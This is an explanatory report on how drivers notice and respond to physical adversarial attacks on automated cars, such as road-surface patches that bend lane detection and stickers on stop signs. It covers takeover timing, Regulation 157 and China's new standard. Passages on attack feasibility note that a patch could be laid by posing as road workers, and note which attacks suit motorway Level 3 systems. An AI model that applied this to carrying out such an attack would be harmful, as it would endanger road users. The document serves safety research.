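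In their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues suggest another reason for the difference between sign and road. They say stop-sign attacks have been around for some time, so the public may have heard of them. If so, publicity made people doubt the AI more on the stop sign, and their years of driving had little effect.

### What viewers thought had happened

Of the 43 people who saw the crash, 28 (65%) blamed a malfunction, error or confusion in the AI, and 19 (44%) said specifically that it had misread the lane lines. Twenty-four (56%) mentioned the condition of the road, and several people mistook the patch for ice or water. One suggested that black ice had made the car swerve into the oncoming lane.

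A driver who suspects ice will expect the car to behave differently than one who suspects the car has misread the road. Any car might slide on ice because the tyres lose grip, and turning the wheel sharply could make the slide worse. On the adversarial patch the tyres grip normally, so a firm correction would bring the car back into its lane. A driver who believes the road is icy may hesitate to make that correction. Slowing down early would help in both cases.

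Viewers didn't always choose between the two explanations. The person who suggested black ice also wanted the car to chime and report that it couldn't detect part of the road ahead.

Of the 57 people who watched the stop-sign video, 54 said that the car or the AI had stopped at the sign, and 13 said that the AI had not stopped or that a human had intervened. These counts add up to 67, so at least ten answers belong to both groups, such as the one in which the AI ignored the sign and the human stopped the car. So between 41 and 44 viewers (72% to 77%) described a stop and no failure.

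Only three of the 57 viewers mentioned anything wrong with the sign, and one of them called it "possibly vandalized", even though all of them had rated a picture of an altered stop sign a few minutes earlier. But they were asked what had happened in the video, so some may have noticed the marks and not thought them worth reporting. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the sign's size, angle and distance in the video may have kept people from noticing the marks.

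After the videos, dirty-road viewers were far less satisfied with the car than stop-sign viewers (by about 2.1 standard deviations), more eager to take over (1.3) and more confident that they would have driven more safely (1.2). On average, neither group believed that an attack was to blame, though stop-sign viewers leaned slightly more towards that explanation (p = .033). Dirty-road viewers agreed more strongly that the situation "was caused by accident", but after a collision, some may have taken this to mean that nobody intended it and others that there had been a crash.

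Stop-sign viewers also trusted AI in driving more than dirty-road viewers did, and the difference widened after the videos (p < .001). Wariness of AI rose mainly among those who had watched the crash. Both groups felt more aware of how cars use AI to perceive the road. Participants also seem to have agreed slightly less after the videos that knowing more about the AI would increase their trust (p = .035), so educating drivers may not reassure them.

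In both videos the attack worked. Viewers of the stop-sign video mostly saw no failure, and so had nothing to hold against the car.

### What drivers wanted the car to tell them

| Information that viewers asked for | Dirty-road video (43 people) | Stop-sign video (57 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An alert, by sound or by sound and display | 79% | 33% |
| An explanation of the AI's decisions | 47% | 19% |
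| An explanation of the AI's errors or uncertainty | 42% | 14% |
| A request to take over | 26% | Not reported |
| Explicit mention of the stop sign | Does not apply | 35% |
| Unsure why anyone would need to take over | Not reported | 44% |

It would be a mistake to conclude from this that drivers want more help with lanes than with signs, because the two groups answered different questions. Dirty-road viewers said what the car should tell drivers so that they "can safely take over the control". Stop-sign viewers said what it should tell them so that they "can avoid the STOP sign violation". Most of the second group had just described a car that stopped properly, and now the survey asked them about a violation. It's no surprise that many were confused. The wording also names the stop sign, which may be why so many asked the car to mention it. (The paper's discussion puts the confused viewers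 at more than half, but its own count is 25 of 57.)

Most of these requests assume that the car can detect that something is wrong. One viewer wanted it to indicate that it "cannot detect road lines so the driver can take over", which is sensible when snow covers the markings. On the dirty patch, the network does detect lines, so this warning would not appear. A few viewers in the stop-sign case wanted a running display of what the AI had detected, but the driver would have to notice that the sign was missing from it.

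### Seeing a difference without suspecting an attack

Nearly everyone rated the altered images lower, which only required comparing images, but hardly anyone thought of an attack. To recognise an attack, a person has to choose it over every other possible cause of the same marks, and most of those causes are far more common.

Suppose, for illustration, that one road patch in a million is adversarial and always looks as odd as the one in the survey, while one ordinary patch in a thousand looks equally odd. A million patches would then include about 1,000 odd but harmless ones and one attack. A driver who assumes that an odd patch is a bad repair would be right 99.9% of the time, however good their eyesight.

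The car's behaviour gives the driver more evidence about whether an odd-looking patch is an attack. Suppose one such patch in a thousand is adversarial, and the car swerves at nine in ten adversarial patches but only one in a thousand harmless ones. If the car swerves, the chance that the patch is an attack rises to nearly half, but by then the car is already leaving its lane.

Drivers who choose an everyday explanation are reasoning well, given the roads they know. But they may wrongly assume that a harmless-looking patch is also harmless to the car's camera. A driver who thinks a stain might confuse the lane keeping is just as well prepared as one who suspects sabotage. Of the dirty-road viewers, 44% did identify a lane-reading error, though they had the advantage of having just watched the car crash.

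### Does experience really explain the answers?

Zhang and colleagues explain their results with mental models, the working pictures of the world that people build from experience. They suggest that participants who viewed the stop sign missed the violation because drivers overshoot stop signs so often. The answers about ice fit this explanation well, but it remains a guess because the study did not vary driving experience.

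The survey recorded how far people drove each year and how often they used driver assistance, but the published analysis doesn't relate either to the answers. Such an analysis could test the explanation's predictions, such as that drivers from snowy states should mention ice more often than drivers from Florida, and that regular users of lane keeping should be quicker to blame the lane detection. A sample of 100 is too small for much of this. About half the participants used driver assistance at least sometimes, which would give roughly 21 users and 22 others among the dirty-road viewers. A comparison that small would reliably detect only a gap of at least about 40 percentage points.

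Even fewer people had experience with automated vehicles (8, or 12 including those who answered "rarely"). The survey therefore provides almost no evidence of how drivers who know automation well would interpret an attack.

The two videos showed different types of attack, and only one ended in a collision. The collision by itself could explain the lower satisfaction, the stronger wish to take over and the loss of trust. Zhang and colleagues accept this possibility for most of these results. To separate the causes, a study would have to show the same swerve with and without a crash.

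The two road images in each pair differed in the size of the oncoming truck and in how the visible part of the participant's own car appeared. Zhang and colleagues expect this flaw to have mattered little because they had told participants to attend to the lane lines. That is a fair defence of the detection ratings, but a weaker one of the safe-driving ratings, since a careful driver would consider an oncoming truck.

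Participants received the Level 2 instruction to supervise the car after they had rated the images, so it can't have affected those ratings. They had the instruction when they watched the videos, which makes it somewhat more telling that most stop-sign viewers still reported no failure.

There is a simpler explanation than drivers' habits for the responses to the stop-sign video. If the car stopped a little past the sign, a viewer who wrote that it stopped was describing what they saw, and might not have noticed where the line was. Asking viewers whether the car had stopped in the right place would have settled this.

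### Years at the wheel and hours with the automation

Driving experience is easy to confuse with experience of automated systems. People learn about roads, weather and other drivers through years of driving, but they form an idea of what an automated system can do by using it. Someone who has driven for thirty years may never have used one.

The evidence on years of driving is thin. Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues (2025), in *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception*, showed 70 people two videos of real automated rides. In one, the car drove faultlessly. In the other, it failed to get through a construction zone, received wrong guidance from a remote support team and didn't explain itself clearly. Each extra year of driving experience went with trust about 0.04 points lower on a seven-point scale, which just missed statistical significance (p = .065). At that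 rate, ten years would make a difference of about 0.4 points, compared with 1.8 points between the faultless ride and the faulty one. The participants recruited were 25 on average, so the estimate is based on few veteran drivers. In the student survey by Garcia and colleagues, driving confidence had no clear relation to trust.

Before the rides, Avetisyan and colleagues showed some participants material on the dangers of automated vehicles and others material on their benefits. The material strongly affected trust at first, but it made no detectable difference once participants had watched the car drive.

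People who consider themselves experts trust automation more. In *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), self-rated expertise correlated with initial trust at .58, a stronger correlation than Garcia and colleagues found among students. After participants in the same research encountered repeated mistakes in a car's explanations, their general trust didn't change, but they felt they understood the car's decisions less well. Self-rated expertise is a poor measure of experience, though, and even real experience is hard to interpret in a survey. In *Trust in Autonomous Vehicles*, Dikmen and Burns (2017) surveyed Tesla drivers and found that experienced Autopilot users reported high trust in it, but drivers who distrusted it had presumably stopped using it.

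Studies that follow the same people over time avoid this problem, and they show that trust rises while the system works. *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) found a steady increase in trust over drivers' first interactions with an automated car. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 45 people completed five 25-minute simulated commutes with a Level 2 system, a day or two apart. Their trust was clearly higher before the fourth and fifth drives than before the first. But this trust comes from ordinary driving and may be misplaced when the car meets an altered sign.

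### When drivers see the automation fail

The closest parallel to a dirty-road attack in this research is *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), a simulator study in which a Level 3 car twice swerved into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. The 40 drivers had held a licence for 14 years on average but had hardly any experience of automated driving. They could watch YouTube on a tablet, and they rated their trust aloud eight times per drive.

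Trust dropped by about a third after the first failure. It was rising again ten seconds after the second failure ended, and it recovered fully by the end of the drive. Drivers paid more attention to the road when the failure occurred, then less again afterward.

Ebinger and colleagues explain the pattern by drivers' mental models of the automation. A failure contradicts the driver's model, so trust falls at once, then recovers as the driver revises the model to account for the failure. The researchers didn't measure these models, and they wrongly predicted from the theory that a late failure would reduce trust less because drivers would understand the system better by then. Trust fell by 31% after early failures and 35% after late ones. With 20 people in each group, they could easily have missed a real difference of 10 points in either direction. Even the "early" group had already spent about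 half an hour with the automation in two previous drives.

Drivers can reasonably regain trust quickly if the fault has gone, but a road patch stays in place. A commuter who trusts the system again by the evening will meet the same patch the next morning, and will see no reason to watch that stretch of road if they blamed the swerve on a passing glitch.

Drivers responded well to danger they could recognise. In heavy rain, with slight swerves and half their payment apparently at stake, they took control an average of 3.3 times per drive, compared with 1.3 times in sunshine. Their trust averaged 3.8 out of 7, compared with 5.7 in sunshine. Because rain, swerves and money came together, it is unclear which of them mattered. But every experienced driver knows rain as a cue, and an attack on a dry, sunny road lacks that cue.

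More visible failures also seem to reduce drivers' trust more. *Understanding drivers' trust after software malfunctions and cyber intrusions of digital displays* describes a simulator study in which 38 people rode in a Level 3 car and experienced two faults. In one, the displays silently stopped showing the turn signals, and in the other, a ransomware message appeared. Reported trust fell after both, but more after the ransomware. A misread sign is more like the first fault because it also happens silently.

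Nkusi and colleagues provide the strongest support for the claim that experience makes drivers' trust more accurate. For 22 of their drivers, the system worked perfectly until the last drive. The other 23 encountered five announced limits on every drive, such as a left turn where the system prompted them to take over and then switched off. Near the end of the fifth and last drive, the system failed silently for everyone. It did not respond to a 10 km/h speed limit sign or the construction barrier behind it, while the display still showed it as active.

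| Response to the silent failure | No earlier limits (22 drivers) | Announced limits on every drive (23 drivers) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intervened only after passing the sign, or not at all | 19 | 15 |
| Of these, came within 1.5 seconds of a collision or crashed | 8 | 4 |
| Crashed | 2 | 1 |

Drivers who had experienced the system's limits reacted sooner (p = .039) and reported lower trust, 3.21 compared with 3.54 on a five-point scale. They seem to have learned something useful from ordinary failures. Of all these experiments, this one is the closest to a situation in which the car fails to read a sign.

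The comparison is weakened because drivers were not randomly assigned to encounter the system's limits. The two groups came from separate studies, one in spring 2024 and the other in autumn. The second group already trusted the system less before its first drive, when neither group had encountered a limit (p = .017). Some of the gap in trust, and perhaps in reaction time, may therefore reflect who signed up. The participants were also driving with Level 2 automation, and the car warned them whenever they looked away for more than five seconds, which it would not do for a Level 3 driver.

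Unannounced failures can instead slow drivers' reactions. Chen and Liu (2025), in *Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles on Driver Trust*, tested 60 people in their twenties who had never used an automated car. In each 18-minute drive, the system misjudged between one and six of 15 events, either missing an obstacle or raising a false alarm. Missed obstacles reduced trust more than false alarms did, yet they also made drivers about 0.4 seconds slower in the next takeover.

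One possible reason is that drivers who no longer believed the system's alerts took a moment to check the road before acting on them. In the Munich study, by contrast, the car announced every limit drivers met before the final failure, which taught them that it had limits and that its warnings were worth obeying. Lower trust helped in one experiment but not in the other, so the level of trust alone is a poor guide to how a driver will respond.

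None of these experiments included an altered object, so it's uncertain how far their findings apply to physical attacks. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) treats as an open question whether experience with one of a car's capabilities gives people accurate or misplaced expectations about another. A driver whose car once failed to respond to a barrier at roadworks might afterwards watch more closely at all roadworks, but not at a stop sign with a few stickers on it.

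## What a Level 3 takeover demands of the driver

Experience may help a driver suspect a failure sooner, but anyone who has been looking away still needs time to resume driving. Suppose a driver is reading messages on a phone when the car chimes to signal a takeover request. The driver has to notice the request, look up, put down the phone, take the wheel and find the pedals, work out what is happening on the road, decide whether to brake or steer, and act. Some of these steps overlap. A driver can grab the wheel while still searching for the problem, so hands on the wheel do not prove that the driver understands the situation.

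### Time to the first response

Researchers time different points in this sequence, such as when the driver's eyes reach the road or the hands touch the wheel. Their most common measure is takeover time, which runs from the request, or from the event on the road that calls for action, to the driver's first braking, steering or press of a button. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average was 2.72 seconds overall, 2.14 seconds at Level 2 and 2.80 seconds at Level 3 and above.

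Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds because the tasks differed so much. Drivers who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds in one experiment, while drivers who got a 60-second countdown in another took almost 20. Comparisons within a study are more informative because only one condition changes at a time.

| Comparison within a study | Change in average takeover time |
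| --- | --- |
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Device held in the hand | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and doing nothing else | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with the hands free, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
| Request given, compared with no request | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound or vibration instead of by a visual signal only | −1.41 s |

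The figures for closed eyes, traffic, and sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies.

The time budget is the time between the request and the moment the automation reaches its limit, such as a collision with a stationary car. Drivers with a longer budget respond later, presumably because they have more time. An earlier review of 25 studies found the same pattern, with drivers taking 1.14 seconds on average when they had 3 seconds and 3.04 seconds when they had 7. People can therefore respond faster than the overall average of 2.72 seconds, and designers cannot safely use that average as the time to allow for a takeover.

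Real drivers may well be slower than these participants. People who have had one takeover in an experiment are a second faster at the next. Even first-time participants know that researchers are studying automated driving, so they have more reason to expect a request than a commuter who has gone weeks without one. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

Pooled estimates also depend on which studies they include. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies at Levels 2 and 3, reports that takeover alerts cut takeover time by 64.7%, while the 0.58 seconds in the table is only about a fifth of the overall average. The two analyses also found opposite effects of traffic, with faster takeovers in heavier traffic in the 51-study analysis.

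### From a first response to informed driving

A takeover can be fast but poor, as when a driver brakes hard after two seconds with a lorry close behind and an empty lane to the left. Martens and Zhang (2020), two of the researchers on the 129-study analysis, point out in their presentation *Transition from automated to manual driving* that they analysed takeover time, not takeover quality. They also warn that averages don't show the drivers who took much longer, and that collisions come from these outliers.

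Suppose, as an invented example, that takeover times average 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds and have the long right-hand tail typical of human response times. One driver in 20 would need more than about 5 seconds, and one in 100 more than about 6.6. Conditions with slower average takeovers also have more variable takeover times (the correlation is .82), so a distraction that slows the typical driver probably slows the slowest drivers even more.

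The time to informed driving can't be measured from brake pedal use, so estimates of it are rougher than estimates of when a driver first responds. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues cite one review that considers less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver to take over successfully, and that found longer time budgets go with better takeovers. Another review they cite considers 10 seconds adequate. If 7 to 10 seconds is about right, a typical driver first touches the controls several seconds before being ready to drive well. During those seconds the driver may still be checking mirrors and working out why the car issued the takeover request.

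### What UN Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems, the type of Level 3 system that carmakers have sold in Europe. It allows speeds of up to 130 km/h. The driver can activate the system only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier or other separation between the two directions of traffic.

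How early the car must ask for a takeover depends on the reason:

- For a planned event, such as the exit at the end of the motorway section, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver does nothing.
- For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, the request must come "upon detection".
- For a failure that keeps the system from meeting the regulation, the request must come immediately, again upon detection.

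The car keeps driving after the takeover request. Within 4 seconds it must strengthen the warning and, unless it is standing still, add a vibration or similar physical signal. If the driver still has not taken over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, switching on the hazard lights and braking to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s². The car must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before beginning this manoeuvre, but it can begin at once after a severe failure.

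The car must wait at least 10 seconds for the driver to take over, but a hazard can arrive much sooner. At 95 km/h the regulation requires the sensors to detect objects at least 82.5 metres ahead (interpolating between the values for 90 and 100 km/h), and the car covers that distance in 3.1 seconds. Braking at 5 m/s² takes 70 metres, so the system has half a second to start braking. A driver who first responds after 2.72 seconds would have 11 metres left. For a sudden obstacle, the regulation relies on the car, which must brake or swerve by itself when a collision is imminent.

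The United Nations rules also distinguish an available driver from an attentive one. To count as available, the driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened and have shown at least two signs of being able to take over within the last 30 seconds. Blinking and deliberate head movements are among the permitted signs. To count as attentive, the driver must be looking mainly at the road or the mirrors, or have their head turned mainly towards the driving task. While the car drives itself, it only has to check that the driver is available, so a driver absorbed in a film still meets the requirement.

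If the driver stops showing signs of being available to take over, the car may take up to 30 seconds to detect this and may then warn the driver for up to 15 more before it requests a takeover. At 95 km/h, the car travels nearly 1.2 kilometres in those 45 seconds. A system that recognises closed eyes directly can act much sooner.

When the car requests a takeover, it must switch off any film or game on its own screens. This requirement doesn't cover a phone in the driver's hand, although the studies found that a handheld device adds more than four times as much delay as a hands-free visual task. The regulation makes some allowance for the driver's difficulty in regaining control by letting the car keep helping with the steering for a while after the handover and gradually reduce that help.

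These details come from the version of Regulation 157 in force since January 2023. A Council of the EU document lists the regulation among those that the responsible UN forum might amend in June 2026, so some details may have changed.

### China's mandatory standard

On 4 August 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published GB 44721-2026, a safety standard for passenger and freight vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to TechNode, it is China's first mandatory safety standard for these vehicles and replaces a recommended standard from 2024.

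A standard will require Level 3 systems to monitor whether the driver is able to take over, according to the newspaper article *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* ("Level 3 automated driving systems must have driver takeover monitoring") (蔺, 2026). The standard also specifies when a system must switch to a minimal-risk strategy and how it must carry out that strategy. Internet Info Agency (2026) described the February draft as requiring the system to start reducing the risk by itself if the driver does not respond to a takeover request.

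Manufacturers must also tell users about the system's limitations and when the driver's role changes. This could help correct exaggerated expectations, but how much it helps will depend on what manufacturers write. A driver who reads that "the camera may not work properly in poor conditions" would not learn that the system may misread a clean-looking sign with a few stickers on it.

The standard also sets a general requirement that the system be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver. Such a driver would read an altered sign correctly, so under a strict interpretation, a car that misreads one falls short, however rarely that happens. But safety authorities may judge the system's performance over all its driving, in which case a rare attack would hardly affect the result.

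### When no request comes

Monitoring the driver helps only if the car detects that the driver needs to take over. Under Regulation 157, every unplanned request starts with detection, and a system that confidently misreads an object detects no problem that would trigger a request. The regulation gives missing lane markings as an example, and these would prompt a request on a snow-covered road but not on a dirty-road patch, where the network still finds lines.

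The required self-checks are designed to detect broken or weakened components. One example in the United Nations regulation is confirming that the sensors have detected an object as far away as the manufacturer says they can. A camera that captures a stained patch clearly would pass this check. The regulation's examples of a failure, such as a broken sensor or the loss of data needed to calculate the car's path, don't fit an adversarial misreading well either.

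Under one clause that comes closer to covering physical attacks, a "single perception malfunction without failure" should not lead to a hazardous event, and manufacturers have to explain how their design prevents this. The requirement makes sense for a flicker in one camera frame, but a patch on the road produces the same error in frame after frame, and it is debatable whether that is still a single malfunction. The regulation also requires protection against cyberattacks but does not define the term, so it is unclear whether a sticker on a sign counts as one.

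A driver who notices something wrong can always override the system, but if they brake without holding the wheel, the car slows down and issues a takeover request while the automation keeps steering. Braking is enough when the system has missed a speed limit. On a dirty-road patch, the car would keep following the bent lane lines, only more slowly, until the driver took the wheel.

Experiments give little direct evidence about how quickly a Level 3 driver would respond without a request. In the analysis by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, drivers took 2.40 seconds on average in the 34 conditions without a request and 2.75 seconds in the 486 conditions with one. These averages are not directly comparable because the drivers had different tasks. The published correlation between the level of automation and the use of requests implies that about 31 of the 34 conditions without a request came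 from Level 2 experiments, whose drivers were supposed to be watching the road. When the same study tested both conditions, a request made drivers faster.

Only about three of the 520 average takeover times come from drivers who were free to look away and got no takeover request. The averages also leave out the worst outcome, because a driver who never responds has no takeover time.

In the commuting study by Nkusi and colleagues, most drivers responded late or not at all to a silent failure, even though they were supervising a Level 2 system. Level 3 drivers who were free to look away would probably do worse.

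In the simulator study by Ebinger and colleagues, Level 3 drivers were free to look away from the road, but they looked at it more when the car swerved. A movement that drivers can feel may therefore partly replace a missing takeover request, but a missed speed limit produces no such movement.

Most evidence from real cars is about the vehicle rather than the driver. Sato and colleagues fed a recorded attack into the software of a real car, which hit dummy obstacles in all 10 trials with automatic emergency braking on. These trials tested whether the car's safety features would prevent a crash, not whether a driver could have corrected the steering.

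### A timeline at 95 km/h

Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system, can drive at up to 95 km/h in Germany, according to a 2026 analysis by S&P Global. At that speed a car covers 26.4 metres per second.

| Event | When the clock starts | Seconds | Metres travelled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Road patch pushes the car out of its lane | Patch begins to affect steering | 0.9 | 24 |
| Attentive driver reacts (the average that Sato and colleagues use) | Driver could first see the danger | 2.5 | 66 |
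| Average first response in the 129 studies | Request or event | 2.7 | 72 |
| Average first response with a device in the hand | Request or event | 3.6 | 95 |
| Car must strengthen its warning | Request | 4 | 106 |
| Walker Smith's minimum for a handover | Car detects the problem | 6 | 158 |
| Car may begin to stop by itself | Request | 10 | 264 |
| Car stands still after braking at 4 m/s² | Request | 16.6 | 351 |

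The first row comes from 80 scenarios based on recorded drives, in which the attack by Sato and colleagues succeeded at least 97.5% of the time and took at most 0.903 seconds on average. On a highway, the attack counted as successful if it shifted the car sideways by 0.735 metres, enough to cross the lane boundary. Sato and colleagues designed the attack with full knowledge of OpenPilot's software. They assumed that the car was driving at the local speed limit, so the 24 metres is only an approximation for a car at 95 km/h.

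An attentive driver reacts 66 metres after the attack takes effect, when the car has already been outside its lane for about 42 metres. A driver holding a phone would need about 95 metres for a first response. Both would probably feel the swerve. Moving 0.735 metres sideways in 0.9 seconds from a straight course requires a sideways acceleration of about 1.8 m/s². Under Regulation 157, carmakers should aim for no more than 1 m/s² in an ordinary lane change. The physical cue would be clear but would come too late for the driver to keep the car in its lane. At best, the driver might still avoid hitting whatever is beside the car.

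A driver already watching the road could react before the patch affects the steering. Three seconds before reaching the patch, the car is 79 metres away. But most participants in the road-patch survey chose not to take over even when shown the patch close up, so an earlier view helps only drivers who consider the patch a danger.

Drivers have more time when the car misses a speed sign. Suppose roadworks reduce the limit to 60 km/h and the car misses the sign. A car that had read it would start braking gently, at 2 m/s², about 105 metres before the sign. A driver who reacts 2.5 seconds after that point has 39 metres left and must brake at 5.4 m/s² to reach 60 km/h at the sign. That is hard braking, but possible on a dry road. Entering the roadworks a little too fast may also do no harm, whereas leaving the lane next to a concrete barrier very probably will.

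With the sign, a driver who is reading may never start to take over, because they have no cue at the 105-metre mark. The timing of sign attacks at this speed is also uncertain. Eykholt and colleagues photographed their altered signs from up to 40 feet (12 metres) away, a distance the car covers in less than half a second, and none of the vehicle tests of altered signs exceeded 70 km/h.

### Attacks that fit today's operating conditions

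The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, a UK government page updated in May 2026, describes systems approved under Regulation 157 as driving on "motorway-type roads". The accident suggested by the stop-sign surveys, in which a car drives through a junction without stopping, therefore hardly applies to these systems. The surveys are still useful as evidence of what people believe about machine vision.

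Lane markings matter all the time on a motorway, so the dirty-road patch is the more relevant threat. On an approved road, the car would be more likely to hit a barrier or a vehicle in the next lane than an oncoming truck. In simulations by Sato and colleagues, the attack made the car hit a concrete highway barrier every time.

Heavy traffic should make a patch less effective. Sato and colleagues designed theirs for free-flowing traffic, with at least 5 to 9 seconds of clear road ahead. In a queue at 60 km/h, Regulation 157 lets a car follow 1.6 seconds, or 27 metres, behind the one in front, so the vehicle ahead would hide much of the road surface until the car had almost reached the patch. An early Level 3 system that worked only in traffic jams was therefore a poor target, and raising its speed limit makes it more vulnerable.

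The attacker also has to lay the patch. Sato and colleagues suggest posing as road workers at a quiet hour, which is riskier on a busy motorway than on a side street. Level 3 cars also carry more sensors than the camera-based system the researchers attacked. Lidar or a detailed map could show that the lane doesn't bend, if the car prioritises them over the camera. None of the vehicle tests described so far used an approved Level 3 car, so they don't show how well these defences work.

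Altered speed limit signs matter because the car has to obey the traffic rules. Hiding a limit would be most dangerous at roadworks, where the map may be out of date. A false sign with a very low limit could make the car brake in fast traffic and endanger the people behind it, though the driver would at least feel the braking.

A car that fails to detect an altered traffic cone might drive into it, and might also fail to recognise that roadworks have begun. The regulation lists roadworks as an example of an event that requires a takeover request, so a car that misses the cones might not issue one. But a real site has many cones, as well as signs and vehicles, and an attacker would have to hide most of them.

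These priorities will change if Level 3 systems move onto ordinary roads. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems in general (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The new regulation is number 185, and the final edits changed its requirements for the fallback, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. Stop signs will matter again if carmakers use the regulation to win approval for Level 3 driving in cities.

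### Level 3 on the road in 2026

Few private drivers can use a Level 3 system, and the number of models offering one has been shrinking in Europe and the US. Mercedes-Benz, the only carmaker to have introduced a Level 3 system in the US, halted its programme there because low speeds, restricted conditions and geographic limits kept demand down, according to a Reuters report in TimesLIVE. The company plans an upgraded system in a few years. S&P Global expected Mercedes to drop Drive Pilot from the revised S-Class and EQS during 2026 and reported that BMW was ending its Personal Pilot L3 with the revised 7 Series. These systems cost €6,000 to €7,000 and worked only in good weather and, until recently, at no more than 60 km/h.

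A country has to adopt Regulation 157 into its own law before drivers can use a Level 3 system there, and S&P Global names Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic among the few that have. The carmaker Stellantis shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025.

China is cautiously moving in the other direction. On 15 December 2025 it approved its first two Level 3 models for public roads, according to People's Daily Online's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving*. The BAIC Arcfox Alpha S may drive itself at up to 80 km/h on designated highways and urban expressways in Beijing, and a Changan model may do so at up to 50 km/h in congested traffic in Chongqing. Only pilot operators may drive them, but the public can book rides.

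Drivers in the Chinese pilots may look away briefly but may not close their eyes for long, leave the seat or unfasten the seat belt. They must respond to a takeover request immediately. The Arcfox has 34 sensors, including three lidars, and the Changan has backups for perception, braking, steering and other functions. When a car misidentifies an object, this redundancy helps only if one of the sensors or perception systems gives a different result.

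S&P Global states that China prohibits hands-free driving at Level 3, which conflicts with this account of the pilots. In the People's Daily Online article, the chief engineer of BAIC's programme demonstrates the car and says the driver can let go of the wheel. Because the article describes the approved cars directly, it is the better source on the pilots, though not on what private owners may do.

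In October 2026, Volkswagen's Chinese business obtained permission to test Level 3 driving and collect data on real roads in Hefei (Vimal, 2026, *Volkswagen cleared for Level 3 autonomous driving trials in China*). Ji Xuehong, director of a car-industry research centre at North China University of Technology, expects large-scale use of Level 3 in China to begin between the second half of 2026 and 2027. S&P Global forecasts that advanced Level 2 systems will spread much faster than Level 3 worldwide until 2030.

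In the US, Ford plans to offer eyes-off driving on affordable electric models from 2028, and General Motors and Honda have also announced Level 3 plans. According to a McKinsey survey cited in the TimesLIVE report, a Level 3 system for highways costs up to $1.5 billion to develop, roughly twice as much as a Level 2 system that also works in cities. If Ford keeps to its schedule, its first customers will be ordinary car buyers, most of whom will never have responded to a takeover request.

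## What drivers do under simulated attack, and what helps them

Most of what researchers know about drivers under attack comes from what people say about pictures and videos. Aliebrahimi (2022), in *Evaluating Factors That Impact Situation Awareness and Takeover Responses During Cyberattacks*, recorded what they do. She put 20 licensed drivers aged 21 to 48 in a driving simulator at Colorado State University. The simulated car was a Level 2 vehicle that kept its lane and its distance at 55 mph. Participants knew that they had to watch the road and take over if needed, but not that the experiment was about cyberattacks. Each of them completed four drives of about four minutes in random order, with a different attack in the last minute of each:

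- A bright light flashed on the windscreen, blocking the driver's view and blinding the car's sensors. After about 30 seconds the car would hit a road worker unless the driver stopped it.
- A stop sign carried stickers copied from the attack by Eykholt and colleagues, and the car did not recognise it.
- The instrument panel went dark and came back on repeatedly.
- The traffic lights at a junction switched between green and red every two seconds.

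Only the stop sign reproduces a perception attack from the research literature. The flashing light also disables the sensors, but no driver would mistake it for an ordinary part of the road.

| Attack (20 drivers each) | Noticed it | Stopped the car | Noticed it but did not stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flashing light | 19 | 13 | 7 |
| Stickers on the stop sign | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| Instrument panel | 19 | 0 | 19 |
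| Traffic lights | 19 | 14 | 6 |

Across all 80 drives, drivers stopped the car in 37, braked without stopping in 8, changed lane in 1 and did nothing in 34. Nine of those 34 drives ended in a crash.

Aliebrahimi treats a complete stop as the right response to all four attacks. That is debatable for the instrument panel attack, because a car with dark instruments can still steer and brake, and stopping in a traffic lane is also dangerous. Across all four attacks, 44% of the drivers who noticed an attack stopped, and the figure rises to 60% when the panel attack is excluded.

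The count of drivers who noticed the stickers is probably too high. After the drive, a multiple-choice question asked participants what unusual thing they had seen. The options were a traffic light that was off, an animal at the roadside, a physical change to the stop sign, and "not sure". Someone who remembered a stop sign but no stickers could easily pick the right answer by elimination. Participants answered a question like this after every drive, so from the second drive on they had reason to look for anything unusual.

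Spotting the stickers doesn't seem to have helped much. Seven of the 15 drivers who noticed them stopped, as did three of the five who didn't, though these groups are too small for a real comparison. The three who stopped without noticing the stickers presumably saw a stop sign, saw that the car was not slowing, and braked, which required no knowledge of stickers or neural networks. Half of the participants let the car run the sign, although all of them were supposed to be supervising.

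Some of those ten may have had a defensible reason. Nobody was on the crossing behind the sign, and running a stop sign in a simulator has no real consequences. Many real cars with cruise control and lane keeping do not respond to stop signs at all, and participants had only a two-minute practice drive to learn what this one could do. The experiment also included no drive in which the car ignored a clean sign, so it can't separate the effect of the stickers from the effect of a car that fails to stop.

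Drivers' responses to the flashing light are better evidence of overtrust than a survey rating. Each flash lasted about five seconds, during which a car at 55 mph covers some 120 metres. Seven drivers noticed the light but did not stop, although for much of the time they could not see the road they were supposed to be watching. Aliebrahimi concludes that they trusted the automation too much. They might have been more careful with a real road worker ahead.

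Drivers did best at the junction with the erratic traffic lights. Aliebrahimi suggests they knew from experience what can happen when someone enters a junction without a steady green light.

### Attacks on the horn, the route and the screen

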